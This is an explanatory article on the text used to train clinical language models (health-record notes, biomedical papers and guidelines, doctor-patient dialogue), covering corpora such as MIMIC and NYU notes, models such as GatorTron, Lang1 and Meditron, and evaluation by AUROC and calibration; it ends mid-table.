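# Training corpora for clinical language models: health records, biomedical literature and doctor-patient dialogue

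## What clinical text is and how a language model is trained on it

A language model is a program that predicts text, and a clinical language model is one trained on medical writing or speech. Its training text, or corpus, comes from three main sources: the notes clinicians write in patients' records; published literature, including papers, guidelines and textbooks; and conversations between doctors and patients. Developers hope medical training will make a model better than a general-purpose one at summarizing long records, assigning billing codes or answering clinical questions. Researchers disagree about whether it does. Part of the difficulty is that the three kinds of text record very different parts of the same illness.

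### One patient in three kinds of text

An electronic health record (EHR) is a patient's file in a hospital's or practice's computer system. It holds coded entries, such as diagnosis codes and medication lists, and free text. A clinical note is a piece of this free text, such as a progress note or a discharge summary. Livieratos, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Clinical Narrative Processing*, observe that clinicians still depend on free text for histories, symptoms and plans that codes cannot convey. *The Word and the Way* (2026) puts such narratives at up to 40% of the data that hospital systems generate.

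Take an invented patient, a woman of 81 with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. She takes apixaban, a blood thinner. After a routine visit her doctor types:

> 81F, perm AF, HTN, h/o TIA. On apix 2.5 bid, tol well. c/o fatigue. No bleeding, no falls. BP 142/78, HR 84 irreg. Wt 57 kg, Cr 1.1. A/P: AF, rate controlled. Cont apix. Labs 6 mo.

Written out, the note describes a woman who has permanent atrial fibrillation and high blood pressure, and who once had a transient ischemic attack, a brief stroke-like episode. She takes 2.5 mg of apixaban twice a day and tolerates it well. She is tired. The plan is to carry on and repeat the blood tests in six months.

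*Extracting information from the text of electronic medical records*, a 2016 review, reports that consultation notes rarely contain grammatical subjects or even finite verbs. *Linguistic and ontological challenges of multiple domains contributing to transformed health ecosystems* (Kreuzthaler, Brochhausen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "MCP, pale, cld, 90/45, 130/min", which an emergency doctor would read as describing a patient in life-threatening shock. "MCP" here means "minimally conscious patient", but in other notes it could mean a joint of the hand. Clinicians can write this briefly because their readers share the context, which a computer program has to recover from the text alone.

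The woman does not appear in the medical literature as an individual. The closest thing to her there is a trial of her drug, such as ARISTOTLE, which compared apixaban with the older blood thinner warfarin. An abstract in the usual journal style would run:

> We randomly assigned 18,201 patients with atrial fibrillation and at least one additional risk factor for stroke to apixaban 5 mg twice daily or to warfarin. Patients in the apixaban group received 2.5 mg if they met at least two of three criteria: age 80 years or over, body weight below 60 kg, and serum creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL or more. Patients on apixaban had 21% fewer strokes or systemic emboli than those on warfarin, and 31% fewer major bleeds.

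The wording is invented, but the trial's design comes from *Pre-treatment lysis time of plasma-derived fibrin clots and bleeding* and the results from *Anticoagulants for Stroke Prevention in Atrial Fibrillation in Elderly Patients*.

Now the consultation itself:

> The doctor asks how she is getting on with the blood thinner. "Oh, fine," she says. "I take the morning one. The evening one I leave some days, so the box lasts till the first of the month." He asks what she pays. "A lot more than for the old one. But with the old one my daughter had to keep driving me in for the blood test." She pushes up her sleeve. "And I get these, look." He tells her they are nothing to worry about and asks if she has had any falls.

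Her weight, her creatinine (a measure of kidney function) and her earlier attack appear only in the note. Nobody mentions them aloud, because they come from a scale or a laboratory or because both people already know them. A recording would also miss what was under the sleeve. *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* (Huang, Jelich and colleagues, 2026) studied 17 Toronto family doctors who had used ambient scribes, software that records a consultation and drafts the note. Fourteen of them described such gaps. One had discussed weight loss and nutrition with a patient who had metastatic cancer. Neither of them needed to mention the cancer, so the draft note left it out.

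Only the abstract explains the dose. The woman is 81 and weighs 57 kg, so she meets two of the three criteria for the lower dose and takes 2.5 mg instead of 5 mg. A doctor reading the note already knows this rule. If a model is trained on notes alone, its training data could include the same combination of age, weight and dose thousands of times without ever including the rule.

Only the conversation reveals that she skips doses, and why. This matters because anticoagulants lower the risk of stroke by about 65%, according to *Assessment of Shared Decision-making for Stroke Prevention in Patients With Atrial Fibrillation*, a 2020 trial report, and almost half of the patients at risk never start them. Patients and clinicians often discuss cost in these visits. *Cost Conversations About Anticoagulation Between Patients With Atrial Fibrillation and Their Clinicians* (Kamath, Giblon and colleagues,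 2021) found such discussions in 63.5% of 411 recorded consultations under standard care, though earlier studies of other kinds of visit reported lower rates.

A real doctor may well have left it out of the note. Weiner, Flanagan and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation*, compared 49 recorded visits to US Veterans Affairs clinics with the notes that followed. They found that 92% of notes included a psychosocial issue when the clinician raised it, compared with 45% when the patient did. The sample is small, with 11 clinicians in one part of the Midwest, but few studies have checked notes against recordings.

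### How training works

A language model processes text as tokens, units roughly the size of a short word or part of a word. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In pretraining, the first stage, developers run the model over a very large corpus and adjust its weights, the numbers inside it that determine its output, so that the tokens which really do come next receive higher probabilities. Nobody has to label anything, because the text itself supplies the right answer at every step. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, write the quantity that training minimizes, the loss, as an average over the T tokens of a passage. In slightly different notation:

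L = −(1/T) · Σ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁), summed over t = 1 to T

Here p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁) is the probability the model assigned to the actual token wₜ given the tokens before it. Suppose a note begins "81F, AF, on" and continues "apixaban 2.5 mg", and for simplicity count "apixaban", "2.5" and "mg" as one token each. If the model assigned them probabilities of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.90, their negative natural logarithms are 2.30, 1.61 and 0.11, and the loss is the average, 1.34. After training on many similar notes, the probabilities might be 0.40, 0.50 and 0.95, which would reduce the loss to 0.55.

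The formula has no term for whether the text is true. If the next words in the woman's note are "tol well", training makes them more probable, whether or not she takes her tablets.

General corpora consist mostly of web pages, plus books, code and academic writing. The Pile, a widely used English corpus, includes articles from PubMed, the US index of biomedical research. A general model has therefore usually been trained on some medical papers before anyone adapts it, but on few hospital notes, which are private and mostly absent from the web.

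Continued pretraining trains an existing model further on text from one field, using the same next-token objective. The original general model is called the base model, and the result is called the adapted model. Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020) made the early case for the method in *Don't Stop Pretraining*, showing gains on classification tasks in four fields, including biomedical papers. Recent projects differ mainly in the text they use. For Italian, Ferrazzi, Franzin and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs for Medical NLP*, combined about 280 million words of theses, drug leaflets and other scientific text with 126 million words from nearly two million emergency-department records. *A visual large language foundational model for medical image recognition* (2026) describes training first on general medical text, then on notes from MIMIC-III, a widely used database of intensive-care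 records.

Continual pre-training can damage abilities the base model already had. In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) trained existing chat models on 9.5 billion tokens of German medical web text, then blended the new weights with the original ones to preserve the models' ability to follow instructions.

Fine-tuning uses examples of a task together with the desired answers: a question and its correct option, a discharge summary and its diagnosis codes, a patient's message and a doctor's reply. It needs far less text. Ferrazzi and colleagues fine-tuned each of their small models on about 5,500 examples, in roughly two hours on a single graphics processor. (Usage varies. Jurafsky and Martin count continued pretraining as one form of finetuning.) A review by Buess, Keicher and colleagues (2025), in *From large language models to multimodal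 AI*, lists corpora that developers use for medical models, and the usual division of labor looks like this:

| Stage | Text usually used | Example | Size given by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web pages, books, code, academic papers | Dolma, three trillion tokens | Jurafsky and Martin |
| Continued pretraining | Papers, textbooks, medical web pages, clinical notes | MedC-K, 4.8 million papers and 30,000 textbooks | Buess and colleagues |
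| Fine-tuning | Dialogues, exam questions with answers, notes with codes or outcomes attached | MedDialog-EN, 250,000 dialogues | Buess and colleagues |

The division is loose. GatorTronGPT, which Livieratos and colleagues describe, was trained on 277 billion words, 82 billion of them from clinical text.

### Training on a record and showing a record

A hospital can give a language model a record without training the model on it. Someone can paste the woman's note into the prompt, the text that a user submits, and ask whether her dose is right. Jurafsky and Martin point out that prompting leaves the weights unchanged. In retrieval-augmented generation, software does the pasting. It searches a database, such as one of current guidelines, and gives the model the relevant passages along with the question. As Buess and colleagues note, this gives the model up-to-date information without retraining,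 provided that someone maintains the database.

Unlike a note in a prompt, which influences the answer to that prompt, a note in a training corpus changes weights that produce the answers for every later user. If the woman's dose changes next week, those weights stay the same. Jurafsky and Martin also warn that people can extract names, phone numbers and other training text from a model, which is a worse privacy problem when the corpus is health records. Developers therefore normally de-identify notes before training, removing or replacing details that could show whom they describe.

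Models adapted to clinical text still need the patient's record as input. *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026) describes fine-tuning a general model on MIMIC-III, with earlier notes as the input and later notes as evidence of what happened next. The fine-tuned model substantially outperformed its base model, which was only prompted. Comparing an adapted model with its own base is the clearest test of what training adds.

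### Two sorts of test

Exam-style questions measure medical knowledge, and the score is the share of correct answers. Common sources are MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and the medical part of MMLU, a collection of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. A question about the woman would give her age, weight and creatinine in full sentences and offer four doses. Its writer would already have picked out the relevant facts and expanded the abbreviations. Public questions also end up in training corpora, which inflates scores.

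In tasks on real notes, the model has to do that work itself. In some, it extracts drugs or symptoms, or fills in a form from a narrative. In others, it makes a prediction. *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026) uses two such tasks: death in hospital, predicted from the notes available one day after admission to intensive care, and readmission within 30 days, predicted from the discharge summary. The drawback is that a model trained on one hospital's notes typically does worse on another's, according to Livieratos and colleagues.

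Neither test measures the quality of free-text answers, which can change separately from test scores. Doll and colleagues had another language model compare answers from before and after adaptation. The adapted models made 90% of their gain in answer quality after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, compared with 3.5 billion for exam accuracy. Only six models could be compared directly, and the difference fell just short of conventional significance (p = 0.06). Clarity and helpfulness leveled off early, while factual accuracy kept improving to the end. Despite the small sample, these results are a reason to distrust fluent medical prose as a sign of medical knowledge.

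The usual score for predictions is the AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For example, a model might predict which of five patients will return to the hospital within 30 days of leaving. It gives risks of 0.80 and 0.40 to the two who return, and 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 to the three who do not. There are six pairs of one returning and one non-returning patient, and the model ranks five of them correctly. It fails on the pair where the returning patient has a risk of 0.40 and the other has 0.60, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

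Calibration is the agreement between a model's predicted probabilities and how often the predicted events occur. Of all patients given a 20% risk, about one in five should return. AUROC doesn't measure calibration because it depends only on the order of the risks. In the example, the risks add up to 2.2 expected returns, and two patients returned. Halving every risk keeps the order the same, so the AUROC is still 0.83, but the expected returns fall to 1.1. Five patients are far too few to judge calibration properly. A doctor deciding whether a stroke risk justifies a blood thinner needs the probability to be right.

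Researchers disagree about what text to train clinical language models on. Some favor health records, because models will have to process them in clinical use. Others prefer papers, guidelines and textbooks, because the knowledge in them is edited and explicit. A third group wants conversations, in which patients describe their own troubles, and a fourth holds that strong general models need no medical training. The groups disagree about whether medical training makes models more accurate and more reliable, what each kind of text omits, how much of it is wrong, whether anyone could identify patients from it, whether machine-written text can replace it, and who may permit its use.

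## The case for training on health records

The case for training on health records is that hospitals want models to summarize clinical notes or make predictions from them, so the models should learn from notes. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (Lehman, Hernandez and colleagues, 2023) describes biomedical papers as fluent and edited, while notes contain slips such as "no evidence of evidence of fracture" and unexplained abbreviations. Little of this shorthand appears on the web.

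Clinical notes are dated, so one patient's notes, read in order, show what her doctors knew at each point and what happened next. A trial abstract, by contrast, gives average results for thousands of people. If an 81-year-old woman on apixaban has a stroke months after a reassuring visit, her record will contain both the visit and the admission. Notes also reflect local practice, such as how a hospital's doctors word their concerns, how soon its wards discharge patients and which claims its insurers reject.

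### The main corpora

Much of the public research relies on records from one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016) describes the release of records for 38,597 adults treated in the hospital's intensive-care units between 2001 and 2012, along with 7,870 newborns. Of the adult admissions, 11.5% ended in death. The team removed names and other identifiers and shifted each patient's dates by a random amount, which placed every stay between 2100 and 2200 but preserved the time between events. To get the data, researchers must take a course on protecting research participants and sign an agreement not to try to identify anyone.

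The successor, MIMIC-IV, covers about 364,627 people and 546,028 hospitalizations, according to *M3*, a paper on using language models to search clinical data. It has fewer kinds of free-text notes than its predecessor. *MIMIC-IV-Note* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2023) describes 331,794 discharge summaries and 2.3 million radiology reports, and MIT's documentation lists no other kinds of note. Anyone who wants daily progress notes on a patient's illness has to use the older database.

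Hospital groups with their own computing power have built far larger corpora. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *A large language model for electronic health records*, trained GatorTron on notes from University of Florida Health, 6 billion words of PubMed papers, and smaller amounts of text from Wikipedia and MIMIC-III. NYU Langone Health, in New York, built one corpus for NYUTron and a much larger one for its successor, Lang1.

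| Corpus | Origin | Size | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III notes | Boston, intensive care, 2001–2012 | 0.5 billion words | ClinicalBERT |
| UF Health notes | Florida, over 126 departments, 2011–2021 | 290 million notes, 82 billion words, 2.5 million patients | GatorTron |
| NYU Notes | New York, inpatients, 2011–2020 | 7.2 million notes, 4.1 billion words, 387,144 patients | NYUTron |
| NYU Notes+ | New York, hospital, pathology and radiology notes, 2003–2023 | 180 million notes, 60 billion words, 11.7 million patients | Lang1 |

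Outsiders can check work on MIMIC, but NYU cannot publish its notes.

GatorTron's results give a first idea of how much a corpus this large helps. The smallest version, with 345 million parameters (weights), is similar in size to BioMegatron, an earlier model trained on PubMed and Wikipedia. Yang and colleagues report eight tests of processing clinical text. Judged by the main score for each test, this GatorTron did better than BioMegatron in seven, by margins from almost nothing to 2.8 percentage points, and slightly worse on questions about medication. It was also trained on about ten times as many words. The largest version, with 8.9 billion parameters, did considerably better, so GatorTron's reputation is partly due to its size.

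### Small models against large ones

Lehman and colleagues ran what became the standard early test, comparing 12 models with 220 million to 175 billion parameters on three tasks: deciding whether a statement follows from a sentence in a note, answering doctors' questions from radiology reports, and finding the sentences in a discharge summary that call for follow-up. The strongest model overall, BioClinRoBERTa, had 345 million parameters and was trained on PubMed papers and MIMIC-III. It reached 90.0% accuracy on the first task. T5-XL, a general model almost nine times its size, reached 86.9% after fine-tuning on the same task, and GPT-3, which the researchers prompted but did not fine-tune, reached 80.5%. GPT-3 did far worse at finding follow-up instructions, partly because the task's labels were vague.

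One comparison isolates the effect of notes. Continuing the pretraining of T5-Base, a small general model, on MIMIC raised its accuracy on the first task from 81.8% to 85.2%, but its score for follow-up instructions (macro F1, where 1 is perfect) rose only from 0.594 to 0.605. The study's own model of the same size, trained from scratch on notes, reached 0.652.

All three tests used text from MIMIC, and every clinical model in the comparison had MIMIC text in its training data, so some of the advantage may have come from familiarity with one Boston hospital. The models are also obsolete. A more durable finding is that knowing medicine and reading a chart were separate skills in these models. PubMedGPT, trained only on papers, beat GatorTron by 10 points on the US medical licensing exam, but GatorTron, an eighth of its size, did better on four of the five measures of handling notes.

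Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines*, tested the idea in a working hospital. They trained NYUTron to fill in hidden words in NYU's clinical notes, then fine-tuned it to predict five outcomes, including readmission within 30 days. From January to April 2022, the model processed discharge notes as doctors signed them, without influencing care. Of 29,286 discharges, 3,271 were followed by a readmission within 30 days, and NYUTron had flagged 82% of those. Only about one in five of its warnings was correct, which means it flagged roughly 13,000 discharges in total. Six doctors reviewed 100 of the correctly predicted readmissions and judged 27 of them preventable.

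The same study tested how much it matters whether pretraining notes are local. With 1,000 labeled examples, NYUTron predicted NYU readmissions better than a model pretrained largely on Florida notes. With the full set of several hundred thousand, the Florida model did about as well (AUROC 0.801 against 0.799), while models pretrained without any clinical notes still scored 0.024 to 0.032 below NYUTron. Notes from a distant hospital were nearly as good for pretraining as local ones, provided that the fine-tuning was local. Jiang and colleagues concluded that good fine-tuning data matter more than pretraining, and advised hospitals with little computing power to fine-tune a clinical model built elsewhere.

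### Lang1

The fullest recent case for training on notes comes from the same group. *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced Lang1 in November 2025, and a revised version gave fuller results the following March (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Lang1 has versions with 100 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. Its corpus combines 80 billion tokens of NYU notes with 627 billion tokens of web text. Notes make up about 11% of the corpus, but training drew equally from the two sources. The 1-billion-parameter version trained on 314.5 billion tokens, which implies about two passes through the notes and a quarter of a pass through the web text. The run took 30 days on 64 graphics processors and cost about $180,000.

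To test it, the team built ReMedE from 668,331 NYU notes. It has five tasks:

- whether a patient will return within 30 days of discharge
- whether a newly admitted patient will die in the hospital
- how long the stay will last, in four bands
- how heavy the patient's burden of chronic disease is, on a standard index
- whether the insurer will deny the claim

The test notes date from 2024, after the last of the pretraining notes, because a hospital would use such a model on future patients.

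The team first tried models zero-shot, giving each the note and the question but no examples and no training on the task. Across the 14 models in this comparison, results on every task except predicting death were poor. In the 2025 version, AUROCs on these four tasks ran from 0.366, which is worse than guessing, to 0.717. Jiang and colleagues suggest that death is easier because the warning signs resemble those in published case reports, whereas web text contains little about readmissions or insurance denials. Fine-tuning changed the picture:

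| Model | Parameters | How used | Mean AUROC | Range over five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lang1-1B | 1 billion | fine-tuned | 0.852 | 0.767–0.959 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | 70 billion | fine-tuned | 0.805 | 0.704–0.915 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | zero-shot | 0.725 | 0.604–0.942 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 billion | fine-tuned | 0.724 | 0.644–0.788 |
| GPT-4o | not published | zero-shot | 0.595 | 0.494–0.698 |

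Some of these comparisons are uneven. The team updated every weight in Lang1 but, for lack of memory, trained only a small add-on to the 70-billion-parameter model. They could not obtain GPT-4o's probabilities, so they asked it each question ten times and counted the answers, a crude method that gives many patients the same score. Newer general models have long since replaced both GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. The table is evidence that fine-tuned small models outperform prompted models of that generation, but it is weaker evidence about current models.

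Lang1's zero-shot scores on science and biomedical reading questions rose steadily throughout pretraining, but its scores on the hospital tasks stayed close to chance or below, even after tens of billions of tokens of notes from the hospital whose patients it was judging. Training it to follow general instructions did not help. In the talk abstract *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (NYU, 2025), Jiang conjectured that pretraining falls short because the internet lacks the specialized knowledge, but that cannot be the whole explanation, since Lang1 was also trained on the notes. A likelier reason is that a discharge summary ends when the patient goes home. Predicting its next word teaches a model how doctors write such summaries, but the summary doesn't record whether the patient came back three weeks later. Fine-tuning teaches the model to connect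 the notes to that outcome.

Pretraining still improved the results of fine-tuning. On readmission, Lang1-1B scored 0.047 higher than an identical model without pretraining, even when both were fine-tuned on all 362,259 labeled notes. The advantage of clinical text was greatest when labels were scarce. With 100 labeled notes, Lang1-1B beat a Llama model adapted to biomedical text by 0.179, and it stayed ahead at every larger sample size. This is the strongest argument for pretraining on notes for rare diseases and small hospitals, where nobody will collect 100,000 examples.

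Two other results should temper it. Llama 3.2 1B trailed Lang1 by 0.128 on average, far more than the 0.047 Lang1 lost on readmission when it wasn't pretrained. The figures cover different sets of tasks, but the gap is odd, and the fine-tuning recipe may have suited Lang1 better. Lang1 also averaged only slightly more than NYUTron on the same five tasks, though it was trained on over 14 times as many words of clinical text. Once a model has several billion words of notes and plenty of labels, more notes seem to add little to these predictions.

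Lang1 also worked outside New York when the team tested it on predicting readmissions in MIMIC-III, a dataset from Boston. A version fine-tuned on NYU's patients came within 0.012 of one fine-tuned on MIMIC's own, and Lang1 beat Llama whichever hospital supplied the fine-tuning data. This is encouraging, but MIMIC-III covers only one other academic hospital, also in the northeastern United States. The pretraining notes, the fine-tuning labels and all of ReMedE come from NYU, as do most of the researchers. The team plans to let trusted outsiders submit models for testing without seeing the notes.

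A single Lang1 model fine-tuned on all five tasks together lost only 0.004 compared with five separate ones. That result is awkward for the most sweeping argument in favor of specialization. Wasi (2026), in *Position: Biomedical NLP Demands Specialization, Not Generalization*, offers a formal proof that general models are unsuited to medicine. Its first step defines the risk of a general model as the number of tasks T, times its error rate, times the cost of an error C. A specialist has one task, so the ratio of the two risks is:

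T · C · (1 − P_general) / [C · (1 − P_special)] = T · (1 − P_general) / (1 − P_special)

Here P is a model's accuracy. The seriousness of an error, C, cancels out of the ratio, so the ratio does not grow without limit as errors become more serious, as Wasi concludes. The factor T appears only because the formula compares one model doing many jobs with another doing a single job. Suppose a hospital has five tasks and every model is right 90% of the time. Under the formula, the general model is five times as risky as one specialist, but the hospital would need five specialists, and their combined risk would equal the general model's. The argument therefore depends on the assumption that specialists make fewer errors, which is the point in dispute. In Wasi's own equation, negative covariance between tasks reduces the total variance, but a later step treats it as adding noise to a general model's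 data. The case for notes has to rest on experiments like NYU's.

### Turning dated notes into prediction exercises

Doctors don't have to annotate notes for ReMedE because the record already contains the labels. For example, software labels a discharge note for readmission by checking whether the same patient was admitted again within 30 days. But each exercise uses a single note, and the team cut every note to its first 512 tokens for fine-tuning, so Lang1's results hardly test the claim that notes teach a model how an illness develops.

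*Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events*, published in May 2026 by three researchers at Lightning Rod Labs, turns hospital records into prediction questions. The researchers took admissions from MIMIC-III with at least nine dated notes each, put the notes in order and picked a random moment before discharge. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general model from Google, received only the notes from before that moment and wrote questions about what might happen next, such as whether the patient would need dialysis. In a separate step, it checked the later notes and answered each question yes or no. The researchers discarded any question that the record could not settle. This left 6,900 questions from 702 admissions, and the answer to a quarter of them was yes.

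In the paper's invented example, a patient with severe pneumonia has been in the hospital for 48 hours and needs more and more oxygen. The question is whether she will need a breathing tube. The model being trained, gpt-oss-120b, reasons about the notes and gives a probability p. Its reward depends on what happened, with y = 1 if she did need the tube and y = 0 if she did not:

r = y · log p + (1 − y) · log(1 − p)

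If the model gives a probability of 0.70 and the patient needs the tube, the reward is log 0.70, or −0.36. If she does not, it is log 0.30, or −1.20. A model that gave 0.99 and was wrong would receive −4.61. Over many patients, a model gets the highest average reward by giving the true probability, so this reward trains calibration as well as ranking. The model attempted each question four times, and training favored the attempts with higher rewards.

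The researchers then tested the model on 500 questions about patients who were not in its training data. AUROC rose from 0.699 for the prompted base model to 0.799. Calibration error, the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies, fell from 0.127 to 0.040. The base model's Brier score, the mean squared error of its probabilities, was 0.1994, barely better than the 0.1996 from giving every question the same probability of 24.8%.

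GPT-5, a stronger general model that the researchers prompted but did not train, reached an AUROC of 0.795 and a calibration error of 0.042. The difference between its results and the trained model's is too small to be meaningful on 500 questions. Training on records therefore brought an open model up to the level of a leading commercial one from 2025, which matters most to a hospital that will not send its notes to an outside company. The labels may be unreliable, because Gemini wrote the questions and answers for both training and testing, and an event that nobody wrote down can count as a no. Clinicians also paste old text into new notes, so a later note does not always contain new evidence.

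### Coded events and released models

Models can also be trained on health records without using any prose. BEHRT and Med-BERT, two of the early models in *A Systematic Survey of Electronic Health Record Modeling* (Ren, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), learn from structured histories, which represent a patient as a sequence of diagnoses, drugs and visits. ClinicalBERT, GatorTron and Lang1 learn from sentences. A coded history of the woman on apixaban would include her diagnosis, prescription and creatinine, but probably not "tol well" or "no falls". Some systems combine the approaches. Foresight, for example, extracts coded concepts from notes and then forecasts further codes.

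Coded histories suit forecasting because they are compact and already in chronological order. However, Stanford HAI's *Why zero shot clinical predictions are risky* places models that generate such histories at roughly the stage language models had reached between GPT-2 and GPT-3, in 2019 and 2020, and recommends checking whether the models rely on administrative shortcuts, such as discharge codes, instead of medical information. Results from these models therefore cannot settle whether clinical prose is worth training on.

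According to Google's *MedGemma 1 model card*, only one of these freely downloadable models, the 27-billion-parameter version that handles both images and text, was trained on "FHIR-based electronic health record data". FHIR is a standard format for exchanging health data between computer systems. The text-only version of the same size was trained exclusively on medical text. The card for a later, smaller version, *medgemma 1.5 4b it*, also lists FHIR-based records. The label alone does not reveal how much of the material was clinical prose, which hospitals it came from or whether it described real patients.

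Google released MedGemma 2 on December 3, 2026. *Introducing MedGemma 2* (Mohta and Golden, 2026) presents it as a base for clinical tools that run on servers or offline devices, and *Google deepens clinical AI push with new open model for developers* (Hughes, 2026) reports that Google trained it to parse health records and medical literature. Parsing a record is a different skill from predicting what will happen to the patient. When *ReMedi* (2026) tested an earlier MedGemma on readmission by prompting alone, the model predicted that nearly every patient would be readmitted. It correctly classified 99.2% of the patients who were readmitted and 0.26% of those who were not.

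## The case for training on biomedical papers, guidelines and textbooks

Developers who train on published text want the corpus to include the knowledge that clinicians assume when they write notes, such as the rule behind the 81-year-old woman's apixaban dose and the mechanisms and trial results that support such rules. Published text also covers diseases that any one hospital rarely sees. Editors or reviewers have checked most of it, and a reader can trace a claim to a named paper. Developers can share much of it, so outsiders can repeat their work, which is impossible with NYU's notes.

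### Sources and licenses

PubMed held over 30 million abstracts by 2020 and was growing by more than a million a year (Gu, Tinn and colleagues, 2020, *Domain-Specific Language Model Pretraining for Biomedical Natural Language Processing*). PubMed Central (PMC) is the US National Library of Medicine's free archive of full papers. Its Open Access Subset, which outsiders may download in bulk and reuse, contained more than 2.75 million papers in December 2020 (*Text Mining Collections*, archived library page). By August 2023, Hernández Cano, Romanou and colleagues could collect 4.47 million (*MEDITRON-70B*, 2023). These collections also include case reports, in which doctors describe a single patient, usually an unusual one.

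Guidelines are much scarcer. Hernández Cano and colleagues found 46,469 guideline documents from 16 sources, which came to only 113 million tokens. Textbooks fall in between. In *PMC-LLaMA*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gathered 30,000 textbooks, which came to about 4 billion tokens. The MedQA exam questions come with a much smaller set. *Augmenting Black-box LLMs with Medical Textbooks for Biomedical Question Answering* (2023) describes it as 18 English textbooks that candidates for the US licensing exam use, plus 33 Chinese ones.

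Not every paper in PMC is free to reuse. According to the library's guide, *PMC Open Access Subset*, license terms vary, and users should check the statement in each article. A dataset of PMC papers on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, sorts them into three groups. Papers under CC0, CC BY, CC BY-SA or CC BY-ND can be used commercially, while those under "NC" licenses cannot. The rest have a custom license or no machine-readable license. CC0 and CC BY are the safest for training, since CC0 waives copyright and CC BY requires only credit. "ND" licenses prohibit sharing altered versions, and it is unclear whether a trained model counts as one.

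In *Licensing for text and data mining (TDM)*, Stühmer (2026) asked the European version of the archive which bulk downloads were open to mining. The archive replied that all of them were, but that users remained responsible for complying with copyright. Most textbooks are under ordinary copyright. Eight of the 16 guideline sources allow others to redistribute their text.

The public guideline corpus is less authoritative than it sounds. *GuideSkill* (2026) reports that 33,058 of its 37,970 documents, or 87%, come from WikiDoc, a medical encyclopedia that volunteers write. *GuideSkill* removed these and filtered the rest, which left 3,938 guidelines totaling about 20 million words.

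### From BioBERT to BioMistral

*BioBERT* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2019) continued the pretraining of BERT, a general model that Google released in 2018, on 4.5 billion words of PubMed abstracts. Some versions also used 13.5 billion words of full papers. The paper reported gains over the best earlier systems of 0.62 points in recognizing the names of diseases, drugs and genes, 2.80 in identifying relations between them, and 12.24 in answering questions. Comparing BioBERT with plain BERT gives a better measure of what the medical text contributed. Plain BERT had already beaten the earlier systems by 7.0 points in answering questions, so the medical text added 5.2. It added about 2.6 points in recognizing names, where plain BERT had trailed the earlier systems by 2.0.

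Gu and colleagues thought BioBERT was held back by the vocabulary it inherited from BERT. That vocabulary came from Wikipedia and books, so it splits naloxone, the antidote to opioid overdose, into "na-lo-xon-e". They trained PubMedBERT from scratch on 14 million abstracts (3.2 billion words) and built its vocabulary from the same text, which made naloxone a single token. PubMedBERT scored 82.4 on detecting drug interactions, compared with 80.9 for BioBERT and 80.0 for BERT. BioBERT scored higher on one test of disease names.

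Researchers still use both models to extract facts from papers. *Exploring transformer models* (El janah, Nachid-Idrissi and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuned models of this type averaged 84 to 90 points at identifying relations, while small generative models given only prompts averaged 37 to 54. Since the generative models had no training on the task, this is mainly evidence for fine-tuning.

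PMC-LLaMA applied the approach to a generative model, Meta's Llama. Wu and colleagues had 75 billion tokens of papers but considered textbooks more useful to a general model because they cover the fundamentals. Each training batch therefore held 15 parts textbook to 4 parts papers and 1 part general text. Training covered the books five times, which implies that it used only about 5 billion tokens of papers, or 7% of the collection.

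Wu and colleagues' own tests support the preference for books. In the 7-billion-parameter version, training on papers alone raised accuracy on MedQA from 44.5% to 44.7% and lowered it on PubMedQA, a set of yes/no/maybe questions about research abstracts, from 73.4% to 69.5%. Adding books brought the scores to 45.6% and 74.6%. The 13-billion-parameter version gained 2.7 points on MedQA from papers and books together, then another 8.2 from fine-tuning on conversations, facts from a medical database, and exam questions with explanations. Their main reported result was an average of 64.4% on three tests, compared with 55.0% for the ChatGPT of the time, and much of that score came from the fine-tuning.

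*BioMistral* (2024) describes a similar adaptation of a model from the French company Mistral, using papers from PMC. It reports better results than earlier open medical models on ten English question sets, which the team also machine-translated into seven other languages.

### Meditron's recipe, step by step

Meditron, from the Swiss university EPFL, is the best documented of these early generative models. Hernández Cano and colleagues began with Llama 2, in versions with 7 and 70 billion parameters, and assembled 48.1 billion tokens:

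| Text | Documents | Tokens | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full papers | 4.9 million | 41.9 billion | 87% |
| Abstracts of papers without open full text | 16.2 million | 5.7 billion | 12% |
| General text | 494,000 | 420 million | 0.9% |
| Guidelines | 46,469 | 113 million | 0.2% |

They then cleaned the text by removing author lists, bibliographies, figures and tables from papers and replacing each citation with a marker giving the cited paper's title and main author. They also dropped duplicates and anything not in English. Removing tables loses information, since trial reports often put their detailed results there.

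The general text was included to keep Llama 2 from losing its existing abilities. It made up only 1% of the training data, compared with the half of Lang1's data that came from the web.

Before the main run, the team tried several mixtures on the 7-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning each version on exam questions before testing it. The table shows PubMedQA separately from the average of the other three tests, which are MedQA, the medical part of MMLU, and MedMCQA (questions from Indian medical entrance exams).

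| Continued pretraining on | PubMedQA | Average of other three |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (Llama 2) | 61.8 | 50.7 |
| Papers | 62.8 | 51.8 |
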